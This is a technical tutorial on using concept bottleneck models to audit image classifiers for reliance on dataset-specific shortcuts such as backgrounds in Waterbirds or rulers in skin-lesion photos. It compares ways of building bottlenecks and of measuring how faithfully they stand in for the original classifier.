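# Auditing a vision model's reliance on dataset-specific concepts with concept bottleneck models

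## What a concept bottleneck model is and what an audit asks of it

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that works in two steps. It first scores an image for a set of concepts, which are visual properties a person can name or recognise, such as "hooked beak" or "forest background". It then predicts the class from those scores alone. Because people can read the scores and the weights on them, they can use a CBM to audit a classifier by checking whether it recognises classes by their defining features or by oddities of its training photographs.

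Bird classifiers provide a simple example of the fault. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear against a bamboo or broadleaf forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

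Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, until it classified every one of these training images correctly. It was right on 97.3% of test images, but on only 60.0% of those in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background (the worst-group accuracy). The average barely reflects this because they weighted each combination by its share of the training set, which is roughly what happens when test images come from the same source as the training images. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training set, so a model could get 40% of them wrong and lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy. The average also doesn't track how bad the fault is. When the same researchers stopped training early, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.8%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 6.7%.

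Newer networks narrow the gap. In *$A^2$* (2026), a classifier on features from a small version of DINOv2, a family of vision networks that learn without labels, scored 88.7% on average and 72.7% on the worst group. With the 1.1-billion-parameter version, the scores were 97.8% and 92.8%. Finding the remaining five-point gap requires sorting the test images by background. People know to do that on Waterbirds because the dataset was designed to test reliance on backgrounds. On an ordinary dataset, someone first has to work out which properties to sort by, and named concepts can help with that.

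### From image to label through concepts

Write *x* for the image. A backbone *g*, which is a pretrained network, turns *x* into a list of numbers called features. A concept layer *h* turns the features into concept activations, one number for each concept. A label predictor *f* turns the activations into a class:

$$y = f(h(g(x)))$$

The backbone and the concept layer together form the concept extractor. What makes the model a bottleneck is that *f* receives the activations and has no other access to the image. As Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, note, *f* is usually simple, often a sparse linear layer, meaning one in which most weights are zero. The score for class *j* is then

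$$s_j = b_j + \sum_k w_{jk}\,c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the activation of concept *k*, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of that concept for class *j*, and $b_j$ is a constant. Suppose that on some photograph "lake" has activation 2 and weight 1.5 for the class waterbird, while "hooked beak" has activation 1 and weight 1. The lake then adds 3 to the waterbird score and the beak adds 1. An auditor can see at a glance which of them did more of the work.

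The first benefit expected of a CBM is that it allows this kind of inspection. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, fitted a CBM to Waterbirds and listed the top five concepts for each class. The lists included "beach", "harbor" and "lake" for waterbirds, and "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. Even a reader with no training in machine learning can see that these concepts describe the background rather than the bird.

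The other promise is that a person can correct the model by overwriting an activation they disagree with and seeing how the label predictor responds. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on knee X-rays, where the model predicts the severity of arthritis from ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. Replacing just two of the predicted concepts with radiologists' values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a version trained with heavy emphasis on predicting severity and little on predicting the concepts, using the true concept values made the error slightly worse, because the label predictor had learned to use activations that no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after.

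The idea of a concept bottleneck predates the name. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces it to attribute-based classifiers from 2009, which Koh and colleagues say lost ground because ordinary neural networks soon beat them on accuracy. Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018), in *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, passed images through a representation made entirely of natural language. In the closest forerunner, *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019) took a trained network that labels every pixel of a street scene and inserted a layer of 70 named parts and materials, such as "door" and "metal". At the best position for the layer, the network lost almost no pixel accuracy. When they set all the evidence for building-related concepts to zero there, the network's score for finding buildings fell from 91.4 to 0.0, while its score for finding cars barely moved.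 Marcos (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, points out the drawback that a highly non-linear decoder sat between the concepts and the output, so there were no simple weights to read.

Koh and colleagues named the CBM and gave a general recipe for building one. They resize one layer of a network to have one unit per concept, and add a training penalty whenever a unit's output differs from the human label for its concept. On a task with 200 bird species, their best version had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the same network without concept training. The recipe needs concept labels for the training images, which are expensive. Vision-language models such as CLIP, which can score how well a text matches an image, have since removed the need for these labels.

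### How a dataset-specific concept becomes a shortcut

A concept is dataset-specific when it predicts the label because of how the images were collected, and so may not predict it in other datasets. Standard training minimizes the average loss over the collected images. If "lake" helps the model classify 95% of the waterbirds, using it lowers that average, and the few exceptions have little effect. The concept becomes a shortcut when the model uses it in place of the features that define the class.

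A classifier can learn to rely on background even from ordinary photographs, without pasted backgrounds. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) trained cat-and-dog classifiers on 400 photographs each and tested them all on the same 129 pictures of dogs with shelves. The training cats were always on sofas and beds, while the training dogs were moved from contexts that often occur alongside shelves to contexts that seldom do. Accuracy fell from 84.4% to 24.0%. At 24.0%, the classifier mistook about three quarters of the dogs for cats, which suggests that it had learned to treat indoor furniture as evidence of a cat.

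Auditors use "reliance" to mean the size of such an effect, or how much the prediction would change if the concept in the image changed. Editing an activation inside the bottleneck is a different operation because it leaves the image unchanged. Neither gives information about causes in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee, which may predict arthritis very well without causing it. A model can still rely heavily on swelling to predict arthritis.

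A bottleneck sometimes protects partly against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues tested this on TravelingBirds, a harsher relative of Waterbirds in which each of the 200 species has its own type of background in training and a different one at test time. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test images wrong and the jointly trained CBM got 48.2% wrong, which is better but still a high error rate. They explain the improvement by noting that many species share a concept like "black wing", so it appears against many backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to tie it to any one of them. I would not expect this to carry over to Waterbirds, where the backgrounds divide along the same line as the classes and a typical waterbird feature nearly always appears with water. Koh and colleagues also warn that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts and on the shift between training and test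 data.

The easy case for an audit is a shortcut that enters a CBM openly, as a named concept with a large weight. A shortcut can also enter under another concept's name. An activation has grounding when it responds to the visual evidence its name refers to, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) reported early on that concepts in these models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. If the activation for "webbed feet" rises with the amount of water in the picture, an auditor who sees a large weight on "webbed feet" will be wrongly reassured that the model relies on the feet.

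A related fault, leakage, occurs when the bottleneck carries information about the class beyond what its named concepts express, for instance in small variations of an activation that a reader would take for noise. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage from poor grounding, because a label predictor that uses only the concept activations can still rely on poorly grounded ones. With either fault, a classifier may use lakes even if its weight on "lake" is zero. Enouen and Galhotra argue that a CBM that finds its own concepts tends to expose shortcuts that may stay hidden among the approved concepts of a CBM trained on human labels.

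Not every shortcut should be removed. An expert may know that a background will still predict the class wherever the model will be used, and Enouen and Galhotra allow for keeping such a concept. Someone who knows the task therefore has to judge what the audit finds.

### Four questions an audit may ask

Suppose an audit turns up "lake" next to the class "waterbird". There are four different things this could be telling the auditor.

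It could be a fact about the dataset, such as that lakes and waterbirds appear together in the pictures. Establishing that doesn't require a bird classifier. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) discovers concepts in a dataset with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses image features as many units, only a few of which are active at once. It then sorts the concepts into target, context and bias by how relevant each is to the class and how strongly it correlates with the label. The method found the backgrounds in Waterbirds, as well as unannotated objects that co-occur with classes in ImageNet, a large general image collection. But a skew in the dataset does not determine how a model uses it. Sagawa and colleagues trained a second network on the same Waterbirds images with a method that minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. With early stopping in both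 cases, this network reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group, against 6.7% for ordinary training.

Reliance on a concept could also mean that the model's features encode it. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the features of a trained network. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that anything downstream uses it, so Koh and colleagues call explanations that rest on probes alone "suggestive but fraught." For example, a general-purpose backbone very likely encodes lakes, regardless of which birds it is later used to classify.

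The auditor may instead have learned what the bottleneck uses, by examining the label predictor's weights and activations. This is what a CBM makes easiest to learn, but the reliability of the answer depends on how well the model's concepts are grounded.

The owner of a deployed model mostly wants to know what the original classifier uses. If the deployed model is itself a CBM, the audit examines that classifier directly. Often it is not, and the auditor fits a post-hoc bottleneck, which adds a concept layer and a new label predictor to a frozen backbone. The new label predictor learns its own weights from the images the auditor uses to fit it, so it may rely on "lake" where the original classifier does not, or miss a shortcut that the original classifier uses.

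*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a way to audit the original classifier directly. The method needs only an audit set of held-out images with ordinary class labels. It extracts candidate concepts from the frozen network's internal activations, then computes, for each image the network got wrong, which changes to those activations would push the prediction towards the right class. If correcting a missed waterbird means increasing the "water" concept, and correcting a false waterbird means decreasing it, the classifier may be relying on water to identify waterbirds.

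### The datasets that recur in this work

CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and is the standard benchmark for CBMs. One annotator per image marked 312 visual attributes. Koh and colleagues reduced these to 112 and used majority vote to give every image of a species the same labels, so an image can be labelled with a leg colour even when the legs aren't visible.

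Waterbirds takes its birds from CUB and its backgrounds from Places, a collection of scene photographs. Its test set splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds, so the rare combinations have enough images to measure. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) also uses a version in which the background matches the label in 100% of cases, so a model has no exceptions to learn from.

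MetaShift contains 12,868 sets of natural photographs across 410 classes, each set defined by a context such as "cat with sink". Enouen and Galhotra use a small version with 2,738 training images, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the misleading property is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

CelebA's training set contains 162,770 images of celebrity faces. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the dataset-specific concept is gender, because only 1,387 of the training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet50 had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but only 41.1% on the worst group.

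ISIC contains medical photographs of skin lesions, which a model classifies as benign or malignant. Seven properties can mislead the model: rulers, ink marks, gel borders, gel bubbles, patches, dark corners and hair. These come from how the picture was taken or from the surrounding skin. They can combine in 128 ways, too many for worst-group accuracy to be practical, so Enouen and Galhotra report how well the model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones.

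## Choosing the model to inspect and fitting a bottleneck to it

The conclusions an auditor can draw depend first on which model they inspect. The weights of a deployed CBM describe the deployed classifier directly. A post-hoc bottleneck is only a stand-in for the original network and may rely on different concepts, so the auditor has to check how well the two match.

The owner can also avoid the problem by deploying the bottleneck in place of the original model. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and how much depends on how the bottleneck is built.

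### Classifiers built as bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues trained CBMs on human concept labels in three ways. The independent version trains the label predictor on the true concept labels and trains the concept extractor separately. The sequential version trains the concept extractor first, then fits the label predictor to the activations that come out of it, mistakes included. The joint version trains both at once by minimising

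$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y(\hat y_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_k L_C(\hat c_{ik}, c_{ik}) \Big]$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong classes, $L_C$ penalises wrong concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With $\lambda$ near zero this is an ordinary network with one narrow layer. As $\lambda$ grows it approaches the sequential version.

On CUB, the joint model (with $\lambda$ at 0.01) had the 19.9% error rate reported earlier, against 24.3% for the sequential model and 24.0% for the independent one. Its average concept error was 3.1%, slightly lower than the 3.4% of the other two, so by that measure its higher accuracy did not come with worse concept prediction. Still, someone who trains a CBM to inspect it has a reason to prefer the sequential model despite its higher error rate, because the class labels never influence its concept extractor. This removes one way that activations can stop matching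 the concepts they are named after.

Part-prototype networks do without concept labels altogether. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, introduced a classifier whose concepts are recurring image patches, which it learns by self-supervision, that is, without anyone naming or marking them. It needs only a class label for each image, as the AIX Group, the research group behind it, points out. The network divides an image into a grid of patches and scores each patch against every prototype. A softmax, which turns the scores into shares that sum to one, makes the prototypes compete for each patch. For each prototype *k* the network keeps only the strongest match anywhere in the image, $s_k(x)$, and the score for class *c* is

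$$\ell_c(x) = \sum_k w_{ck}\, s_k(x), \qquad w_{ck} \ge 0$$

Most of the weights are zero and none are negative. A patch of forest can therefore add to the landbird score but cannot subtract from the waterbird score. The configuration that *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) used for chest X-rays had 768 prototypes. The prototypes have no names, so the auditor has to look at the patches that best match each one and decide what they have in common. This isn't always possible. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes with no clear meaning.

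### Four ways to fit a bottleneck to a frozen backbone

A post-hoc bottleneck takes much less compute because only two light layers need fitting. The four constructions below get their concept activations from different sources. Importantly for an audit, however, they all train the label predictor on the dataset's true labels and don't use the original classifier's outputs.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from example images. For each concept they take 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, from a separate annotated dataset. They run the images through the backbone and fit a linear boundary between the two groups. The direction at right angles to that boundary, $v_k$, becomes the concept vector, and the activation on a new image is the projection of its features onto it:

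$$c_k(x) = \frac{\langle g(x), v_k\rangle}{\lVert v_k\rVert^2}$$

A sparse linear predictor then maps activations to classes. If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, the example images are unnecessary, because CLIP's text encoder turns the word "stripes" into a vector in the same space. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took such words from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday facts, by collecting what each class has, is made of or is part of.

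The loss of accuracy varied widely. On skin lesions, a bottleneck of only eight clinical concepts ranked malignant above benign almost as well as the original model, scoring 0.947 against 0.963 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with concepts learned from images and to 60.0% with concepts from text. Accuracy may fall because a concept is missing from the list, or because the backbone does not encode it in a way that a linear boundary can separate. Koh and colleagues found signs of the second problem in an ordinary bird classifier, where linear probes got 9.3% of the CUB concepts wrong, about three times the error rate of their CBMs.

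Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a hybrid that adds a second predictor, which works directly on the backbone's features to capture what the concepts miss. It brought CIFAR-100 accuracy back to 68.0%. The hybrid is poorly suited to an audit, however, because the second predictor again lets the model use shortcuts that bypass the named concepts.

The label-free CBM removes the need for both example images and a CLIP backbone. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked the language model GPT-3 for the features that identify each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted phrases that were too long, too close to a class name, near-duplicates of each other or absent from the training images. CLIP scored every training image against every remaining phrase. The concept layer, a linear map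 on the features of whatever backbone the auditor chooses, learns to reproduce those scores by maximising

$$\mathrm{sim}_k = \frac{\bar q_k^{\,3} \cdot \bar P_k^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_k^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert \bar P_k^{\,3}\rVert}$$

Here $\bar q_k$ contains concept *k*'s activations over the training images and $\bar P_k$ contains CLIP's scores, both standardised. Cubing each entry gives the strongest matches the most weight. Oikarinen and colleagues dropped any concept whose similarity on validation images stayed below 0.45, then fitted a sparse label predictor with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

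On ImageNet this gave 4,505 concepts and 71.95% accuracy, against 76.13% for the original network. On CUB it gave 211 concepts and 74.3% accuracy, against 76.7%. A full run took between a few minutes and 20 hours on a single graphics card. The wording of the prompts matters for an audit because it affects which concepts the bottleneck contains. For CUB, the researchers asked only for identifying features, so a bottleneck built the same way for Waterbirds might not include "lake" as a concept.

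CLIP scores a whole image, so a high score for "hooked beak" doesn't necessarily mean that a beak is visible. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) therefore takes its training signal from Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around whatever a text describes. The detector receives each training image with the list of concepts for that image's class. Boxes above a confidence threshold are kept, and concepts with no remaining boxes anywhere in the training set are dropped. The remaining boxes provide yes-or-no concept labels. The concept layer learns to predict these labels, partly from crops of single boxes, and a sparse label predictor follows as before. This method requires running the detector on the entire training set, but no hand labelling. One weakness is that the detector searches only for concepts on the list for the image's own class, so a lake behind a landbird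 goes unlabelled unless "lake" is on the landbird list.

All of these constructions begin with a list of concepts. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reverse the order. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features for CC3M, a collection of about three million web images, by minimising

$$\lVert \hat a - a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert u \rVert_1$$

where *a* is the feature vector of an image, *u* holds the activations of the autoencoder's units and $\hat a$ is the feature vector rebuilt from them. The first term keeps the rebuilding accurate and the second keeps most units silent. Each unit has its own direction in CLIP's space, and its name is whichever of the 20,000 most frequent English words lies closest to that direction. The autoencoder never sees the classification task, so Rao and colleagues could train it once and reuse it for ImageNet, Places365 and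 both CIFAR datasets, fitting only a new sparse label predictor each time. The names vary in quality. In a user study, the images that activated a unit looked less consistent to people the further the unit's direction lay from its word.

### Equal accuracy, different evidence

A stand-in can match the original model's accuracy without making the same predictions, because accuracy compares each model with the labels, not with the other model. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of birds appear against their usual background. On test images with the same proportions, a model that uses only the background would be 95% accurate, and so would a model that ignores the background and misidentifies one bird in twenty. If the original is the first kind and the stand-in is the second, the audit will clear a classifier that relies entirely on backgrounds.

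The label predictor can also get its accuracy from activations that mean nothing. Srivastava and colleagues proved this for a concept layer filled with random numbers. Let the backbone produce *d* features and let the original be a linear classifier on them with weight vector *w*. With *k* random "concepts", the expected squared error of the best linear imitation satisfies

$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d$$

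where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The reason is simple enough. Once there are as many random directions as features, the directions cover the whole feature space, and the label predictor can undo the projection and apply the original weights. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that it often takes fewer. If the features really occupy only *m* dimensions, *m* random concepts are enough, and they write down the predictor that recovers the original's output exactly.

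The result applies to real bottlenecks such as the label-free CBM for ImageNet, which has 4,505 concepts on a backbone with 2,048 features. A predictor free to use all the concepts could copy the original model whatever the concepts were called. The limit of about 30 non-zero weights per class prevents this, which is why Srivastava and colleagues compare bottlenecks at a fixed small number of effective concepts. With that number at five, their method beat the earlier ones by 4 to 51 percentage points.

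An audit of the original model therefore has to establish both that the bottleneck behaves like the original and that the bottleneck's activations mean what their names suggest. A bottleneck can pass either test and fail the other. The names can be wrong because the auxiliary dataset is mismatched or because machine-made labels contain systematic mistakes, so they need separate checks. The measures below test only whether the bottleneck behaves like the original.

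### Measuring how well a stand-in fits

The most direct check is to run the original model and the bottleneck model on the same held-out images and count how often they choose the same class. But the overall agreement rate can mislead. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet50 classified 97.3% of the Waterbirds test images correctly. A bottleneck model that recognised every bird perfectly would agree with it on those images and disagree on all its mistakes, which is where its reliance on backgrounds shows. Agreement on the images that the original model gets wrong should therefore be reported separately.

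Agreement also ignores everything except the winning class. A finer measure is the share of the variance in the original's outputs that the concepts can explain:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{var}(Y - \hat Y)}{\mathrm{var}(Y)}$$

*Y* holds the original model's outputs, and $\hat Y$ is their best linear reconstruction from the concept activations. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *ANYBOTTLE* and warn against reading it naively. It is close to 1 for a Discover-then-Name bottleneck with 4,096 units and small test sets, because that many units can reproduce almost any set of outputs. An auditor should fit the reconstruction on one set of images and compute the measure on another. Even then, it describes what the concepts could explain, and the label predictor may weigh them differently.

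Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, built a stricter test, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF. They aimed it at methods that find concepts inside a trained network without labels and give each concept an importance for each class. SURF adds up the concepts in the way a reader of the explanation would, multiplying each activation by its importance and summing, and then compares the result with the network's real outputs for all classes. It reports two errors. One is the average absolute difference in raw class scores. The other works on probabilities:

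$$\mathrm{SURF_{EMD}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i} \lvert p_i(x) - \hat p_i(x)\rvert$$

This is the share of probability that the explanation assigns to the wrong classes, from 0 for a perfect match to 1.

To test SURF, Kumar and Ahuja prepared three explanations of a ResNet-50 for Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects. The first copied the network's final layer, so it was perfect by construction. The second kept the copied directions but had random importances, and the third was entirely random. SURF's probability errors were 0, 0.862 and 0.883, which ranked the explanations correctly. An older measure, which trains a small network to rebuild the features from the concepts, found 9.0% agreement for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the entirely random one. Another measure gave the second explanation a perfect score because it doesn't use importances. Agreement can also mislead,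 since the second explanation picked the same class as the network on 97.5% of images despite its large probability error.

They then tested seven published methods, with five concepts per class, and concluded that none was faithful. The best, a sparse autoencoder, had a probability error of 0.195. Its reconstruction differed from the network's estimates of age from face photographs by 3.67 years on average, compared with the network's own error of 5.14 years.

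The verdict is perhaps harsher than an audit needs. The autoencoder matched the Caltech-101 network's predicted class on 99.2% of images, and the network was wrong on about 4.4%, so the reconstruction must have reproduced most of the mistakes too. That would be accurate enough for auditing which errors a concept explains, but not for claiming how far removing a concept shifts the model's confidence.

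Kumar and Ahuja did not test CBMs, which they regard as replacements for a network rather than explanations of it. But both error formulas need only two sets of outputs, so an auditor can compute them for a post-hoc bottleneck with a linear label predictor. The penalty that keeps a label predictor sparse also tends to shrink its scores, so some of the error may reflect lower confidence rather than different evidence. It therefore helps to report agreement alongside the error.

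### AnyBottle: adding concepts where the stand-in falls short

AnyBottle, which Stammer and colleagues published in October 2026, uses the model under study when choosing concepts. It starts with a frozen backbone, a pool of 8,192 unnamed concepts from a sparse autoencoder, and a black-box classifier on the backbone's features, called the "teacher". In their image experiments, the teacher is a small two-layer network. The bottleneck, or "student", starts with one concept and gains another each round.

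Each round begins with a residual fit. Let $Y_T$ be the teacher's outputs on all *N* images and $C_S$ the activations of the concepts selected so far. Ordinary least squares finds the weights $\hat W$ that best reconstruct the teacher's outputs, and what remains is the residual:

$$R = Y_T - [\,C_S,\ \mathbf{1}\,]\,\hat W$$

The column of ones accounts for the teacher's average output, so a concept active on nearly every image gets no credit for matching that average.

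The method then looks for concepts that could fill the gap. It takes the 200 images with the largest residuals and finds the patches that most influence the teacher's output, using gradients. For the student no gradients are necessary, because each concept's contribution belongs to the patch where that concept is most active. Patches that matter to the teacher and not to the student are the round's blind spots. Pool concepts that are strongly active there, on at least three images, go onto a shortlist of up to 30. The winner is the one whose activations over the whole dataset line up best with the residual:

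$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^{\top} R\rVert_2}{\lVert c_j\rVert_2}$$

For example, suppose the student for Waterbirds has only the concepts "hooked beak" and "webbed feet". In a photograph of a distant gull over a lake, the teacher is confident that the bird is a waterbird, but the student isn't. The patches that influence the teacher's prediction lie on the water, where neither of the student's concepts peaks. The method shortlists a concept from the pool that responds to water, and adds it to the bottleneck if its activations track the residual across the dataset.

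Selection stops when no candidate scores high enough, when the student's accuracy on validation images comes within a set tolerance of the teacher's (0.1 percentage points in the image experiments), when neither accuracy nor explained variance has improved for a set number of rounds, or when the rounds run out. The method keeps the concept set with the best validation accuracy. It then trains a final label predictor that works with any number of concepts, added in the order they were discovered, so easy images need only a few.

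| Dataset | Classes | Concepts selected | Accuracy relative to teacher (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (common objects) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines-15 | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

The accuracies average over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. On average across the six datasets, the student used 145 concepts and was 0.4 points less accurate than the teacher. When Stammer and colleagues picked concepts at random instead, the student used 231 and was 2.1 points less accurate than the teacher. Skin lesions were the hard case, partly because the autoencoder had learned from general web images. Before they adapted the autoencoder to the task, the student was 12.4 points less accurate than the teacher.

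AnyBottle's bottleneck tends to reproduce shortcuts that the teacher relies on. Stammer and colleagues list this as a limitation, but it is the method's most useful property for someone auditing a biased classifier. None of the six datasets has a planted shortcut to test it on. However, one of five skin-lesion concepts that the researchers drew at random for display was "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", and hair is among the seven misleading properties of ISIC, which hints that the bottleneck may have reproduced a shortcut. The concept's presence doesn't establish how much weight it carries. The bottleneck can also miss a shortcut entirely if the autoencoder's pool has no concept for it.

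Two design choices weaken AnyBottle as a stand-in for the teacher. The final label predictor learns from the true labels, so the teacher influences which concepts enter the bottleneck but does not directly set their weights. AnyBottle can also stop once the student matches the teacher's accuracy, even if much of the teacher's output remains unexplained. On Flowers-102, the student is more accurate than its teacher, so the two must disagree on some images. An auditor could turn off the accuracy condition and continue until explained variance levels off.

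### Which construction for which question

When the classifier in use is already a CBM or a PIP-Net, the auditor should inspect it directly, since fitting a substitute model would only add error. An owner who hasn't trained a model yet and can afford concept labels might choose a sequential CBM to help with later audits. PIP-Net suits an owner who has no concept labels but whose auditors are willing to interpret image patches.

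An auditor who only wants to know whether a backbone encodes rulers or ink marks can use the concept vectors of a post-hoc CBM without fitting the label predictor. Example images are also the safer source of concepts in specialised fields, because both Yuksekgonul and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues caution that CLIP is less reliable on medical concepts. For ordinary photographs and a suspicion the auditor can put into words, a label-free CBM can cover whole scenes such as "forest", while VLG-CBM is better suited to objects that a detector can box, such as a sofa. Discover-then-Name is more useful to an auditor with no prior suspicion, because nobody has to think of its concepts in advance.

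The stand-in can show what the original classifier uses only if it learns from the original's behaviour. With AnyBottle, the auditor can use the deployed classifier as the teacher, provided its backbone and gradients are accessible. With the other post-hoc constructions, the auditor can fit the label predictor to the original's outputs instead of the true labels. Similarly, Kumar and Ahuja grouped images by the network's predicted class, right or wrong, before searching for concepts. Replacing labels with predicted classes changes nothing on images the original classifies correctly, and Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet50 classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. The fit therefore needs held-out images, including enough waterbirds on land for the original to get some of them wrong.

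## Choosing concepts that can show a bias and that people can review

A bottleneck can give weight only to the concepts on its list. If "lake" is missing, a bird classifier may depend on lakes while its audit shows reasonable weights on beaks and feet. Such omissions are common because people usually write concept lists to describe the classes, while dataset bias tends to lie in backgrounds, watermarks, or traces of the camera or the hospital.

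Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much gaps in a concept list matter. They trained networks on tasks such as estimating bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as biased only if adding the same signal to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. They then applied TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept defined by example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they were among the concepts tested. When the list held only ordinary clinical concepts, a statistical test found no significant difference between the biased network's scores and a normal network's. TCAV was poor at detecting the blur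 even when the blur was on the list.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median rating of a biased classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with TCAV. The median with TCAV fell to 2 only among people who knew in advance which kinds of signal to suspect.

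### What each source of concepts leaves out

Expert attributes are usually the cleanest source of concepts but also the narrowest. CUB's attributes, such as wing colour and head pattern, describe only the bird. A CBM built on them can show that a model leans too heavily on one plumage colour, but it has no concept for water. Experts can fill this gap if the auditor asks them what else differs between the two classes' photographs. A dermatologist who has photographed skin lesions will probably think of rulers and ink marks.

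Language models produce longer lists at little cost. LaBo, which Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Language in a Bottle*, prompts GPT-3 for 500 sentences about each class, splits them into short phrases and removes the class names. From the resulting set *S* of candidates for a class, it selects a subset *C*, by default of 50 concepts, that scores highly on

$$F(C) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C} D(c) + \beta \sum_{s \in S} \max_{c \in C} \cos(s, c)$$

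The first term rewards discriminability. For each concept, LaBo averages CLIP's similarity to the training images of every class and rescales the averages into shares $p(y' \mid c)$ that sum to one. Then

$$D(c) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid c) \log p(y' \mid c)$$

is highest when the concept matches the images of a single class. The second term rewards coverage. It adds up how close each candidate phrase is to the nearest selected one, where $\cos(s, c)$ is the cosine similarity of the two phrases in CLIP's text space.

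Neither discriminability nor coverage measures bias. A shortcut can score as high on discriminability as a real class feature, so "lake" would do well on Waterbirds if GPT-3 had proposed it. Coverage is measured only against the sentences GPT-3 wrote, and the photographs cannot add concepts to them. A single sentence about lakes among hundreds about plumage would also add little coverage, because it resembles few of the other candidates.

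The selection rule also weakens the concepts' grounding. Yang and colleagues showed annotators the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for each concept. On average over 11 datasets, the annotators agreed that the concept applied to only 14.1% of the images, compared with 22.5% when concepts were picked at random from the candidates. Yang and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's difficulty with more specific phrases, and note that blurry CIFAR images made the task harder. Some concepts, such as where the Arctic tern breeds, could not be visible in an image. These problems are hard to detect from accuracy, which with all the training data averaged 85.7% for LaBo's selection and 85.1% for random selection.

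Changing the prompt to ask about a class's usual surroundings helps with backgrounds. Oikarinen and colleagues used this kind of prompt, and *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reproduces worked examples for it. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the examples include a pond, a net, a rod and bait. An auditor of Waterbirds should use this prompt. But a language model given only the class name can suggest where tench usually appear, and can't identify a dataset-specific cue such as one hospital's stamp on its X-rays.

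Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of lists built from class names in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, and take their concepts from image descriptions instead. A multimodal model writes several captions per image, a filter removes class names, and a text classifier predicts the class from the captions. They then delete one phrase at a time, and the phrases whose removal most lowers the score for the right class become concepts. This can reveal a background that nobody suspected, if the captions mention it. The captioning prompt asks for attributes such as colour, shape and parts, so an auditor should also ask for the setting and any visible text or marks.

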